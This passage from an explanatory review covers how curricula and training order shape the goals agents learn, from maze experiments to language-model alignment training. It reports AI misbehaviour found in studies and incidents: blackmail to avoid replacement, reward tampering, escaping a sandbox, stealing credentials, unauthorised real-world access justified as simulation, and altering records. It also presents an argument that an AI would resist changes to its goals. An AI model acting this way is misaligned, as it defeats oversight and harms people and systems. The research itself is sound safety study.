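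Finding the right levels helps only if the agent can still learn from them. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) trained agents on simulated physics tasks for two billion steps. In the most complex tasks, prioritised level replay kept favouring levels that the agents rarely solved, while the agents' predictions distinguished less well between good and bad outcomes. Limiting the size of the network's weights and changing how it predicted returns improved performance under prioritised level replay, ACCEL and Sampling for Learnability, without changing how they chose levels. The findings do not establish what caused the decline, but they suggest that an agent could keep a proxy goal even after the adversary had found the levels that expose it, and that long training could make regret estimates less reliable when they depend on the agent's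 own predictions.

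## How the order of training tasks shapes the learned goal

A curriculum can change the mix of training tasks (which tasks the agent meets and in what proportion) or their order. The regret-based methods change both by raising the share of distinguishing levels and replacing levels as the agent masters them. To isolate the effect of order, an experimenter has to give every agent the same tasks in the same amounts and vary only the sequence.

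### Easy examples first

Researchers originally ordered training tasks to help a model learn a skill, much as schools teach simple concepts before difficult ones. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, gave this idea a formal definition. Let P(z) be the distribution of examples that the model should eventually master. At stage λ of training, which runs from 0 to 1, the model trains on the distribution

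Q_λ(z) ∝ W_λ(z) · P(z)

One definition of a curriculum gives each training example z a weight W_λ(z) between 0 and 1 at each stage λ. The weights favour easy examples at first, never fall, and all reach 1 by the end. The training examples also become more varied at every stage. A curriculum is therefore a sequence of changing mixes of examples, so mix and order are hard to separate.

In one curriculum learning experiment, a neural network learned to classify small images of rectangles, ellipses and triangles. It trained first on squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then on the full range of shapes. It made the fewest errors when it spent the first 128 of its 256 passes through the data on the easy shapes. A network that trained on both sets mixed together made more errors, about as many as one that switched after 16 passes. Because the mixed training included the same images, this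 result suggests that their order contributed to the improvement.

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, tested the idea on a much larger scale, with over 25,000 image classifiers. Their curricula enlarged the training set over time, adding images from easiest to hardest, hardest to easiest, or at random. With standard training times, the three orders performed almost equally well. None was significantly better than ordinary training once the researchers allowed for the 180 growth schedules they had tried. Any small benefit seemed to come from the growing training set.

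Starting with easy images helped when training was very short or many labels were wrong. But with 20% or 60% of labels wrong, the best schedules left out the mislabelled images, so that gain came from changing which images the model trained on. Wu and colleagues caution against applying their conclusions to very different tasks.

Networks that saw the hard images first learned them sooner, so order did affect training even though final accuracy was about the same. For goal misgeneralisation, the equivalent would be two agents that earn the same training reward but pursue different goals. Hacohen and Weinshall (2019), in *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks*, prove that, under mild conditions, an ideal curriculum does not change the best solution to the training problem. But an intended goal and a proxy goal can both be at or near that solution, so order could still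 influence which one the agent learns.

Recent work on reinforcement learning also uses order mainly to build skill. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) compares a designed curriculum with random sequences of environments. Agents trained on the designed curriculum always succeeded. With the shorter of two training budgets, the success rate was 10% after random sequences and 13% after the same sequences sorted by complexity. With the longer budget, random sequences averaged 63%. Since sorting by complexity made little difference, most of the designed curriculum's advantage must have come from something else, such as how well its environments prepared the agent for later ones.

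*Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) represents a curriculum as a graph, where an arrow from one environment to another means that training on the first should help with the second. The agent moves along an arrow only when its average return reaches a threshold. This ensures that the agent is competent before it advances, but not that it has learned the intended goal. For example, a mouse that has learned to run to the corner would pass every maze with cheese in the corner and carry this proxy goal into the next stage.

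### The case for teaching a goal early

Some alignment researchers hope to shape what an agent pursues by choosing the order of its training tasks, on the hypothesis that a goal learned early persists and influences later learning. This hypothesis is associated with shard theory, which draws on similarities between AI training and how people learn during their lives. Shard theorists expect advanced AI to have a collection of desires that different situations activate, rather than one coherent objective, and they call each such influence on behaviour a shard. Quintin Pope, one of the theory's leading researchers, discussed both possibilities in an interview with AXRP (2023).

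In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Alex Turner applied the theory to an AI meant to make a lot of diamonds, a goal he chose because it avoids the complexity of human values. The AI would first learn about the world by predicting data and imitating people, which should give it a concept of a diamond. Early reinforcement learning would then reward it for approaching diamonds, strengthening the connection between that concept and its choice of actions. Later tasks would make it more capable while still leading it to diamonds. Once the AI understood that further training could change its goal, it would have a reason to prevent this, because it would make fewer diamonds if it stopped valuing them.

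Turner offered this as a plausible story whose details might be wrong. In *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Nate Soares argued that training only on diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards them. He argued that training the robot to think would also reward other things, such as understanding the world, and could create goals unrelated to diamonds. He also expected the early goal to be a collection of proxies, such as glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being near a diamond. Turner agreed that it might be hard to instil the right goal and called this a primary way his story could fail. But he thought fairly simple measures would probably solve the problem, and regarded it as a question for research.

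In *What I mean by alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all*, Soares adds that such training might only make an AI care a little about diamonds in some contexts. The early goal could then survive but have little influence on the AI's most important decisions. Later training might also reduce that influence. For example, if gaining resources or power helped with almost every later task, training would keep strengthening the tendency to seek them.

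The disagreement is partly about whether the early goal is the right one and partly about whether it lasts. Turner's argument that early goals last depends partly on the agent understanding its own training, which researchers cannot test with simple game-playing agents. But they can test whether ordinary training leaves earlier goals in place.

### Agents trained on two goals in turn

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Brown and Edward Young trained agents in small random mazes, each containing an object such as a red diamond. An agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. The objects came in three colours and four shapes, which gave 12 possible goals. Twelve agents each trained on one of these goals for three million steps. Brown and Young then made eight copies of each agent and trained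 each copy for another three million steps on a different one of the eight red or black objects, which produced 96 more agents.

All 108 agents were tested in mazes containing two objects. Adding one new colour and two new shapes gave 276 possible pairs, and each agent made 100 attempts at each pair. Training had not determined what the agents should do in these tests. An agent that had always found a single red diamond could have learned to seek red things, diamonds, or any object.

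The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used the Elo system, which ranks chess players, to score each object for each agent, fitting the scores to three-quarters of the pairs. The scores then identified the agent's preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure covers a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. An agent's preferences in some tests therefore predict its preferences in others, but predicting them from its training is harder.

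Goals learned in the first stage of training persisted after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on the red cross. Two-stage agents showed the same pattern on average. Agents trained on more colours and shapes generally pursued more kinds of object.

When the two goals shared a colour or shape, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for the shared feature and made the new one harder to learn. An agent trained on a red object of another shape and then on a red cross had a stronger preference for red, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

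In the training records, performance usually dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly. Some agents had no such drop, apparently because the new goal had a feature they already pursued. An agent that seeks red things can find a red cross without noticing its shape, and since it already earns nearly all the available reward, it has little reason to learn about crosses. In a maze containing only a red cross, the goals "reach red things" and "reach crosses" lead to the same behaviour.

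The order of training tasks mattered when the two goals shared a feature. Agents were often much less likely to value crosses if the cross came second in training than if it came first. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

### Learning as repeated projection

To explain these results, Brown and Young developed a model called latent policy gradients, which predicts an agent's preferences from the goals it trained on. The model assigns a value to each feature, such as red or cross, and adds up an object's feature values to get the value v of the object. The predicted probability that the agent reaches a lone object before time runs out is

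P(reach) = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ)

Each training stage raises or lowers the features of the current goal until the goal's total value reaches a fixed target, 1/τ. The number τ represents how imperfectly the agent learns to pursue its goal, so a smaller τ means a higher target and a more reliable agent.

Suppose that all features are equally salient, meaning equally easy to learn. Let w be the list of feature values before a stage, and let φ be a list with a 1 for each feature of the goal and a 0 for every other feature. The values after the stage are then

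w_new = w + [(1/τ − φ · w) / ‖φ‖²] φ

Here φ · w is the goal's current value, and ‖φ‖² is its number of features, which is two. The formula divides the shortfall equally between the goal's colour and its shape. The combinations of values that give the goal its target value form a flat surface, and each stage projects the agent's values onto the current goal's surface by moving them to the nearest point on it.

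In this example, the features red, diamond and cross start with values of zero, and the target is 2. Training on the red diamond must bring the sum of red and diamond to 2, so each gains 1. When the goal changes to the red cross, red already contributes 1, so red and cross each gain 0.5 to make up the remaining 1. The table compares the results of different training sequences.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
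|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Many alternations between the two | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The third row reproduces all three findings. The value of diamond stays at 1, red rises to 1.5, and cross reaches only half the value it has for an agent trained on the red cross alone. If this agent were offered a cross and a diamond, both in a colour it doesn't value, it would choose the diamond in about 62% of the cases where it reached either, even though its latest goal was a cross. If the training order were reversed, it would choose the cross at the same rate. If training alternates between the two tasks many times, the difference between the two orders disappears.

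The model also explains why order has little effect when goals have no features in common. Training on a blue diamond and then a red cross gives blue, diamond, red and cross a value of 1 each, and so does the reverse order.

Real agents learn some features more easily than others, so the full model also includes a matrix of saliences. The fitted saliences were 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black, which was also the colour of the walls. These values fit the behaviour of the agents trained on a single goal. The red-cross agent mostly sought crosses, but the red-diamond agent preferred red things to diamonds.

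### How much of the effect is due to order?

With one set of 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents, the model identified the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs. A version that ignored the order of the two stages by treating them as simultaneous achieved 87.1%, and one that used only the latest goal achieved 77.3%. These agents' preferences therefore depended substantially on their earlier training, but including the order of the stages made the predictions only slightly more accurate.

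This average could hide larger effects, because it includes agents trained on only one goal and agents whose two goals had nothing in common. Including order improved predictions somewhat more in a harder test, where Brown and Young fitted the model to single-stage agents and used it to predict the preferences of two-stage agents. The prediction error was 0.185 with order, 0.202 without it, and 0.378 for uniform guesses. They acknowledge that the model may not fully capture the effects of order.

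All the agents used the same kind of convolutional network and the same training algorithm, and none had more than two stages of training. The researchers trained each agent with only one random seed. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments, changing only the seed could reverse an agent's preference, so averages over many agents are more reliable than comparisons between individual agents. The model assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which may not hold for complicated goals.

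### Early proxies can persist too

If early goals persist, developers could teach the intended goal before the agent learns a proxy. But a proxy learned first could persist too. This is a serious concern because early training tasks are often simple and uniform, so more proxy goals are consistent with them. The agent that Elliott and colleagues trained to find cheese also began with simple policies. An easy-to-hard curriculum might therefore establish a proxy before the agent meets any situation in which the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behaviour.

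Brown and Young's model can illustrate both possibilities. Suppose the designers want an agent to seek crosses of any colour, and train it on a red cross, then a blue one, then a black one. With equal salience and a target of 2, the value of cross is 1 after the first stage, 1.5 after the second and 1.75 after the third. The colours end at 1 for red, 0.5 for blue and 0.25 for black. Keeping the shape constant while varying the colour has strengthened the intended goal, but red, from the first stage, remains the strongest accidental preference. Offered a red diamond and a green cross, this agent would still choose the diamond about a third of the time.

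Further training with single crosses would not reduce the value of red unless a red cross had become worth more than the target. To correct the preference reliably, the designers would need situations that distinguish red objects from crosses, such as mazes where going to a red object that isn't a cross wastes time. The model's equation for mazes with a second, unrewarded object shows how this could work.

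If the agent that first trained on the red diamond now has to reach a red cross, with a red diamond left in the maze as a distraction, the model predicts that it will at first reach the diamond 67% of the time, the cross 24% and neither 9%. The first update then raises the value of cross about eight times as much as the value of red, and lowers the value of diamond. Changing what the second stage contains can therefore counteract a preference from the first. This is a calculation from the model, not an experimental result.

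Longer training reduced misgeneralisation in Cheese on a Dish even without an adversary, which is some evidence that early proxies can fade. The persistence of early proxies could also matter for language models, which developers train in several stages. In some experiments, each stage rewards a more serious form of misbehaviour.

### When an easier task teaches the wrong behaviour

Simplifying a task can also mislead an agent by changing which action is right. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) study when this happens in *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning*. In their terms, the target task is the one the agent should eventually perform, and source tasks are the easier ones used to prepare the agent for it.

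The main example is a version of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes. At each step, a hidden variable determines whether pushing the box into its goal gives a reward of +10 or −10. The box is yellow when the reward would be positive and blue when it would be negative. Blue is three times as common as yellow, so the agent should wait until the box turns yellow before making the final push.

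A designer might try to simplify the game by making the box permanently yellow. But this changes only the colour, and the hidden variable still determines the reward. The expected reward for a push becomes

¼ × 10 + ¾ × (−10) = −5

The agent therefore learns never to push the box into the goal, which is right in the simplified game but wrong in the original. Starting the agent and the box close to the goal is a safer simplification. It shortens the puzzle, but yellow still means that a push will earn a reward.

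Li and colleagues turn this contrast into a general test. An edit to the task is safe if knowing about it would not help someone predict the rewards that follow, once they know what the agent observes and which action it takes. Moving the box passes this test, but fixing its colour fails because a push on a yellow box is worth 10 in the original game and −5 on average in the edited one.

When an edit passes for a set of decisions, the researchers prove that the best choices in the source task are also best in the target task, at least in situations that an optimal agent can reach in both. Their algorithm finds the largest set of features a designer can safely change. It needs a causal diagram showing which variables in the target task affect which others, but not the exact strength of each effect.

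Safe edits alone don't guarantee a good curriculum. In another example, an agent makes two decisions, and the best policy earns 0.95 on average. One source task teaches the right first decision but the wrong second one. Another teaches the right second decision but overwrites the first. The agent earns 0.55 in the target task after the first source task and 0.5 after both. Alternating between the two source tasks doesn't help, because each undoes what the other taught. This differs from the red diamond and red cross, where one set of preferences could satisfy both goals.

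To prevent overwriting, each source task must preserve every correct decision the agent learned from earlier tasks and, if possible, add new ones. In Sokoban, the curriculum can begin with the final push and work backwards, placing the agent and the box further from the goal each time. This kind of curriculum provably never loses a correct decision, provided that the agent learns an optimal policy for each source task and that its current observations contain everything relevant from the past.

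The researchers tested the idea with four automatic curriculum generators, including prioritised level replay. When the generators could fix the colour of the box, the agents failed to learn the target task. When the researchers prohibited this, agents trained with each of the four generators learned the task efficiently and did better than agents trained only on the target task. The results were similar in a maze where the goal's colour showed when it was safe to step on it.

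These experiments tested whether an agent learns to perform the target task, and failures showed up as low reward in that task. Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when a source task passes the researchers' test. Placing the cheese in the top-left corner of every maze is a safe edit by their definition, provided the agent can see the cheese, because the best action in each maze stays the same. The theorem guarantees that a corner-seeking mouse's choices in those mazes are also correct in the target task, but it does not cover what the mouse will do when the cheese is somewhere else.

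## Training language models on scenarios that expose unintended goals

A language model's training situations consist mostly of text, so developers can directly write situations in which intended and unintended goals lead to different behaviour. In one well-known test, a model handling a company's email learns from the messages that the company is about to replace it and that the person carrying out the replacement is having an affair. The goals "serve the company by legitimate means" and "stay in operation at any cost" ordinarily lead to the same behaviour, but here the first would lead the model to accept its replacement and the second could lead it to resort to blackmail. Researchers call such a scenario a honeypot because it offers a tempting but unacceptable way to reach a goal.

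Training on such scenarios involves four steps:

1. The developers write scenarios in which the intended behaviour and a tempting alternative diverge, usually with a language model's help.
2. The model responds, and a grader judges each response. The grader may be a fixed rule, a person or another language model.
3. The developers train the model on the results. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates approved responses. In reinforcement learning, it keeps producing its own responses and receives the grades as rewards.
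4. The developers decide where in the training sequence the material belongs. A model normally goes through pretraining on a vast body of text, then fine-tuning on conversations, then reinforcement learning on tasks. Midtraining adds a further stage of reading documents between pretraining and fine-tuning.

Training on these scenarios is a form of adversarial training if they target the current model's failures, and a form of curriculum learning if developers choose the scenarios' proportions and order.

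Some studies of this kind of training report benchmark scores, which are results on a fixed set of test items. Others report behaviour rates, which are how often the model does something in certain scenarios. Neither measure identifies the model's goal. To identify one, researchers would have to show that a single objective predicts the model's choices across many situations where rival objectives would lead to different choices, much as Brown and Young did with pairs of coloured shapes.

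### Generating failures automatically

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) automates most of these steps. The system, developed in a research programme at the AI company Anthropic, starts with one example of a model's bad behaviour. An agent built on a language model proposes a hypothesis about which kind of query causes the failure, then generates variations, each at most two changes away from an earlier hypothesis. For every hypothesis, the system generates 20 harmful queries and 20 benign ones that resemble them. Before proposing new hypotheses, the agent receives the model's failure rates on earlier ones, so the search adapts to the model's weaknesses.

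The benign queries prevent the model from learning an overly simple rule. In most of the conversations used to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth, the user rejected a correct answer. In the benign ones, the user correctly rejected a wrong answer. Without these, a model could have scored perfectly by never changing its answer.

A second agent fine-tunes the model, adjusting the mixture of harmful, benign and ordinary training data after each attempt. Zhang and colleagues aimed for a failure rate below 5% while losing no more than 1% on tests of general ability. For a final test, they reserved some hypotheses that differed from those used in training. On these, a version of Qwen-2.5-7B trained against sycophancy failed 5.3% of the time and was too defensive on 1.1% of benign queries.

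The improvement was smaller on a sycophancy benchmark from other researchers, where the rate fell from 68% to 42%. The two tests measure sycophancy differently, but the contrast suggests that categories held out by the agent that generated the training data may be a fairly easy test of generalisation. Similar training for political neutrality raised the score on an outside benchmark from 45.7% to 70.4%. These results do not show what goal the model was pursuing when it agreed with users, because they measure only its behaviour.

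Adaptive search appeared to help. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues generated ten times as many prompts as they needed without adapting them, kept the tenth that drew the worst responses, and trained the model on corrected answers. The model still failed 12.7% of the time on categories of jailbreaks that were held out from training and combined several simple tricks. But A3 also adjusts its data mixture repeatedly, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the search.

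The method worked less well on Llama-3.1-8B. This model lost general abilities so easily that the agent devoted 85% of the training data to ordinary material, and sycophantic failures fell by just over two percentage points. Zhang and colleagues recommend including safety data in the main post-training mixture instead of adding it to a finished model.

### Automating the choice of training method

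A3 searches for failures and data mixtures but keeps the basic training method fixed. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) automates the choice of method too. For each of ten failures, the researchers ran five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic language model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and received its scores from a separate evaluator. The agents shared their results and continued for up to 48 hours. They were not allowed to use benchmark data or imitate a stronger model, and another copy of Claude checked their code for violations.

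The evaluator used three to five benchmarks for each failure. On each benchmark, it calculated the share of the gap to a perfect score that training had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. The evaluator then took the geometric mean across benchmarks, which favours similar progress on all of them. For example, closing 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks gives a score of 43%, whereas the ordinary average would be 63%. If the model doesn't improve on one benchmark, its overall score is zero.

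| Failure | Behaviour that counted against the model | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating under pressure something it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group determine the content | 60% |
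| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for unnecessary advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated belief | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark hidden from the agents. The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods and tested their choices with Petri, a tool in which a language model acts out scenarios to provoke misbehaviour. The trained models behaved better in almost every comparison, across conversations of one, three and five turns. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But the improvement did not generalise when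 the agents optimised for only one benchmark. This resembles the earlier finding that training against one style of attack can give narrow protection.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the humans tackled, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. On deception, the six human ideas closed 20% of the gap on average, according to a summary by Anthropic. But the comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Each of the agents' winning scores was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably inflated it. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

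In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its usual alignment training. Within about 60 hours, it found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the safety gap in Petri tests, compared with 72% for the released model. The comparison covered only the same ten failures, so it does not show that the two models were equally well aligned overall.

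The agents need a benchmark to optimise, so they cannot fix a failure that nobody has recognised or that is too rare to measure. The researchers did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of the reported methods came from these attempts.

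The benchmarks show that models can learn to avoid several recognised ways of exploiting a proxy. But even a large reduction in reward hacking is weak evidence about unknown proxy goals, because the benchmarks do not test whether the models now pursue what users want in situations where no benchmark distinguishes this from pursuing a proxy.

### Test-like scenarios and reasons

Developers can make training scenarios resemble the test as closely as possible, or try to teach the principles behind the right response. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares these approaches using honeypots in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misaligned behaviour after different kinds of fine-tuning.

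| Fine-tuning data | Approximate size | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios in which the model resists temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios in which it also discusses its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set with such discussion | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

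The first training set contained about 10,000 examples, and the model made the right choice in every one. Training the model to imitate them reduced misalignment only modestly. To get better examples, the researchers generated new responses with added instructions about honesty, openness and respect for human decisions, then removed those instructions before training. The new responses explicitly weighed the ethical considerations, whereas the earlier ones had often just ignored the temptation.

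The advice data differed much more from the tests. The user faced the dilemma, and the model only recommended what to do, without using tools or acting for itself. The responses followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants the model to have. When the researchers omitted a final step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution better, the misalignment rate was 19%, so the improvement depended on the quality of the responses as well as their ethical subject matter.

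On a broader automated assessment of behaviour, the model trained on advice did best overall, while training on scenarios resembling the honeypot tests brought little benefit outside them. Such training can therefore make a test a less reliable warning sign without removing the wider problem. Kutasov and colleagues saw a similar pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on synthetic honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training scenarios. The two models also differed in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

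The researchers think Claude 4 misbehaved because its safety training consisted mostly of conversations without tools. In an unfamiliar dramatic situation, it may have fallen back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a story. They tried to change those expectations by training models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefits of the constitutional documents persisted through reinforcement learning on tasks designed to discourage harm.

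Variety within the scenarios also helped. Kutasov and colleagues took ordinary conversations containing harmful requests, added descriptions of tools the model didn't need, and made the background instructions more varied. Reinforcement learning on a mixture that included these conversations improved honeypot behaviour faster than training on the simpler ones alone, even though the users' requests were unchanged.

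All of these measurements concern behaviour. A low blackmail rate could reflect better values, but it could also partly reflect evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested.

### The same examples, different values

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to measuring what a model has learned to value. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on the same statements of cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. These preferences are consistent with valuing affordable things, valuing American things, or simply liking certain cheeses. Before fine-tuning, the researchers had trained one copy on documents that explained the preferences by affordability and the other on documents that explained them by attachment to America.

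The copies then generalised differently. The affordability model favoured cheaper options in subjects such as art, transport and fashion, while the other expressed more pro-American political opinions. The fine-tuning data was consistent with both values, so the difference came from the documents. This experiment addresses the central problem of goal misgeneralisation more directly than a blackmail test does. But the researchers measured stated preferences and opinions, and a model could express a value without pursuing it when acting autonomously.

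Li and colleagues also tested the method on agents that could do harm to avoid being replaced. Training on documents that explained how a model should think about self-preservation, then fine-tuning on simple conversations, cut the rate of misaligned behaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning, without the documents, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%. With much more fine-tuning data, this simpler method matched the combined approach on Qwen3-32B, so the documents' advantage may shrink as other training increases.

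The researchers then compared ways of writing the principles. All versions had the same five core rules. One added explanations of the values behind them, and another of the same length added more detailed rules. Both additions reduced misaligned behaviour, but the explanations were better at stopping the model from reinterpreting its safety rules to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with the core rules alone, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the explanations.

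OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) gives a less encouraging result. It trained one model on about 230,000 documents in which fictional AIs chose the aligned action and another on documents in which they chose the misaligned one. A third model skipped this stage. All three then trained on reasoning tasks in mathematics, coding and related question answering. On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the model trained on aligned documents gave the most aligned answers and the one trained on misaligned documents gave the least, as expected. On more realistic conversations, these two models mostly produced similar results. Average scores on tests of agents' behaviour did not differ significantly among the three models.

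These findings may be compatible with the more successful experiments. OpenAI deliberately omitted safety training after training on the documents, whereas Li and colleagues found that documents and fine-tuning worked much better together than either did alone. Kutasov and colleagues also used reinforcement learning that targeted harmlessness, while OpenAI's targeted reasoning. The documents differed too, so the experiments do not establish which difference mattered. They do show that a model's good answers to questions close to its training material are weak evidence of how it will behave as an agent.

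Training on documents can also encourage the behaviour that developers want to prevent. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues report preliminary experiments showing that training on documents about Claude's tendency to exploit its rewards could increase or decrease that behaviour, even though the documents contained no demonstrations of it.

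Passing the blackmail tests also does not rule out other failures. In follow-up work on a wider range of simulated deployments, Anthropic described agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

### A curriculum that teaches the wrong lesson

Training scenarios can teach misbehaviour if they reward the tempting alternative to the intended behaviour. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained language models on a sequence of environments that began with simple specification gaming and became increasingly easy to exploit. They then tested whether the models would tamper with their own reward functions, something the models had never been trained to do.

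*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports tampering in fewer than 1% of responses in environments that the researchers had kept out of training. Retraining the models not to game their tasks did not eliminate the tampering, and neither did training them to be harmless. Defences that correct only the simple forms of misbehaviour may therefore fail to fully remove the more serious form.

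Several goals could explain the behaviour that the experiment measured. The reward was also wrong during training, so the original fault was specification gaming, but its spread to an act that training had never rewarded resembles goal misgeneralisation. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* cautions that the curriculum was artificial and that similar behaviour might not arise in realistic training.

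Later work made the training more realistic. *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) applied large-scale reinforcement learning to a model similar in size to Anthropic's Opus models. It used 80 environments from real production training that were known to be exploitable. The resulting model's misbehaviour went well beyond the exploits it had learned in those environments. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it escaped its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to obtain an answer key. It would also tamper with its reward. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks.

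The researchers deliberately selected exploitable environments, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training has this effect, but it shows that misbehaviour can spread without a curriculum that leads step by step towards tampering. The model appeared aligned in tests with no clear grader or no high-scoring way to misbehave, and the researchers found no evidence that it sought to preserve itself or sabotage research. They would probably have missed the problem if they had used only scenarios without an obvious score to pursue.

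Qi and colleagues describe the model as seeking reward within each episode. That description fits its behaviour but does not explain why it seeks reward. OpenAI defines reward-seeking as behaviour that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. This definition covers both a model that values a grader's approval and one that seeks approval to protect another goal, for instance by avoiding modification.

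### Alignment environments in reinforcement learning

Scenarios that reward restraint can counteract some of this pressure. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. One recurring fault was biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence selectively to justify continuing its task. In the incident that most concerned Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 kept saying it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it had reached the real internet.

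Anthropic built a few training environments intended to teach appropriate limits. In one kind, it altered an existing task so that a legitimate obstacle made success impossible, then rewarded the model only if it accepted failure without trying to bypass the obstacle. These tasks can distinguish the goal "complete the task" from "complete the task by permitted means", which ordinary solvable tasks may not do. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these environments and one without. It released the latter, partly because employees found it more usable and weak evidence suggested that the environments made the model lazy.

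To test the effect of such training, Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from partway through reinforcement learning and continued training it on a broader set of alignment environments. It then compared the result with the released Mythos 5 in 12 simulated scenarios that were not used in training. A language model graded biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The average was 5.2 at the common starting point, 4.1 for the released model and 2.8 after training with more alignment environments. These scores measure behaviour in a small set of scenarios and do not show that the model had acquired a different goal.

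Anthropic now regards leaving out the environments as a mistake, but it found no single root cause of the biased reasoning. Milder forms occurred during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training continued, so the training did not seem to reward them consistently. Some computer tasks could not be solved because of design flaws, and in these Mythos 5 occasionally excused reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning that the environment was simulated, which was true in training. Anthropic suggests that training mostly in simulations may bias models towards assuming they are in one whenever they are uncertain.

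Tests before release did not reveal how severe the problem was. The version without the alignment environments did slightly worse, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. No test paired a task that was impossible within its permitted scope with mixed signals about whether the cybersecurity exercise was real. Anthropic has since added such tests and expects that other gaps remain.

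## How removing one proxy goal can strengthen another

A counterexample in training rules out only the goals that earn a low reward on it. The learner may then settle on any goal that still earns a high reward, including another proxy.

Suppose the cheese always lies on a dish in the top-left corner, a setup that combines two of the environments Abdel Sadek and colleagues built. "Reach the cheese", "reach the corner" and "reach the dish" then all lead to the same behaviour. The table shows the score for each goal in other mazes, with 1 for getting the cheese and 0 for missing it.

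| Maze | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | Reach the dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese on the dish, in the corner | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cheese on the dish, elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cheese in the corner, dish elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese and dish in separate places, corner empty | 1 | 0 | 0 |

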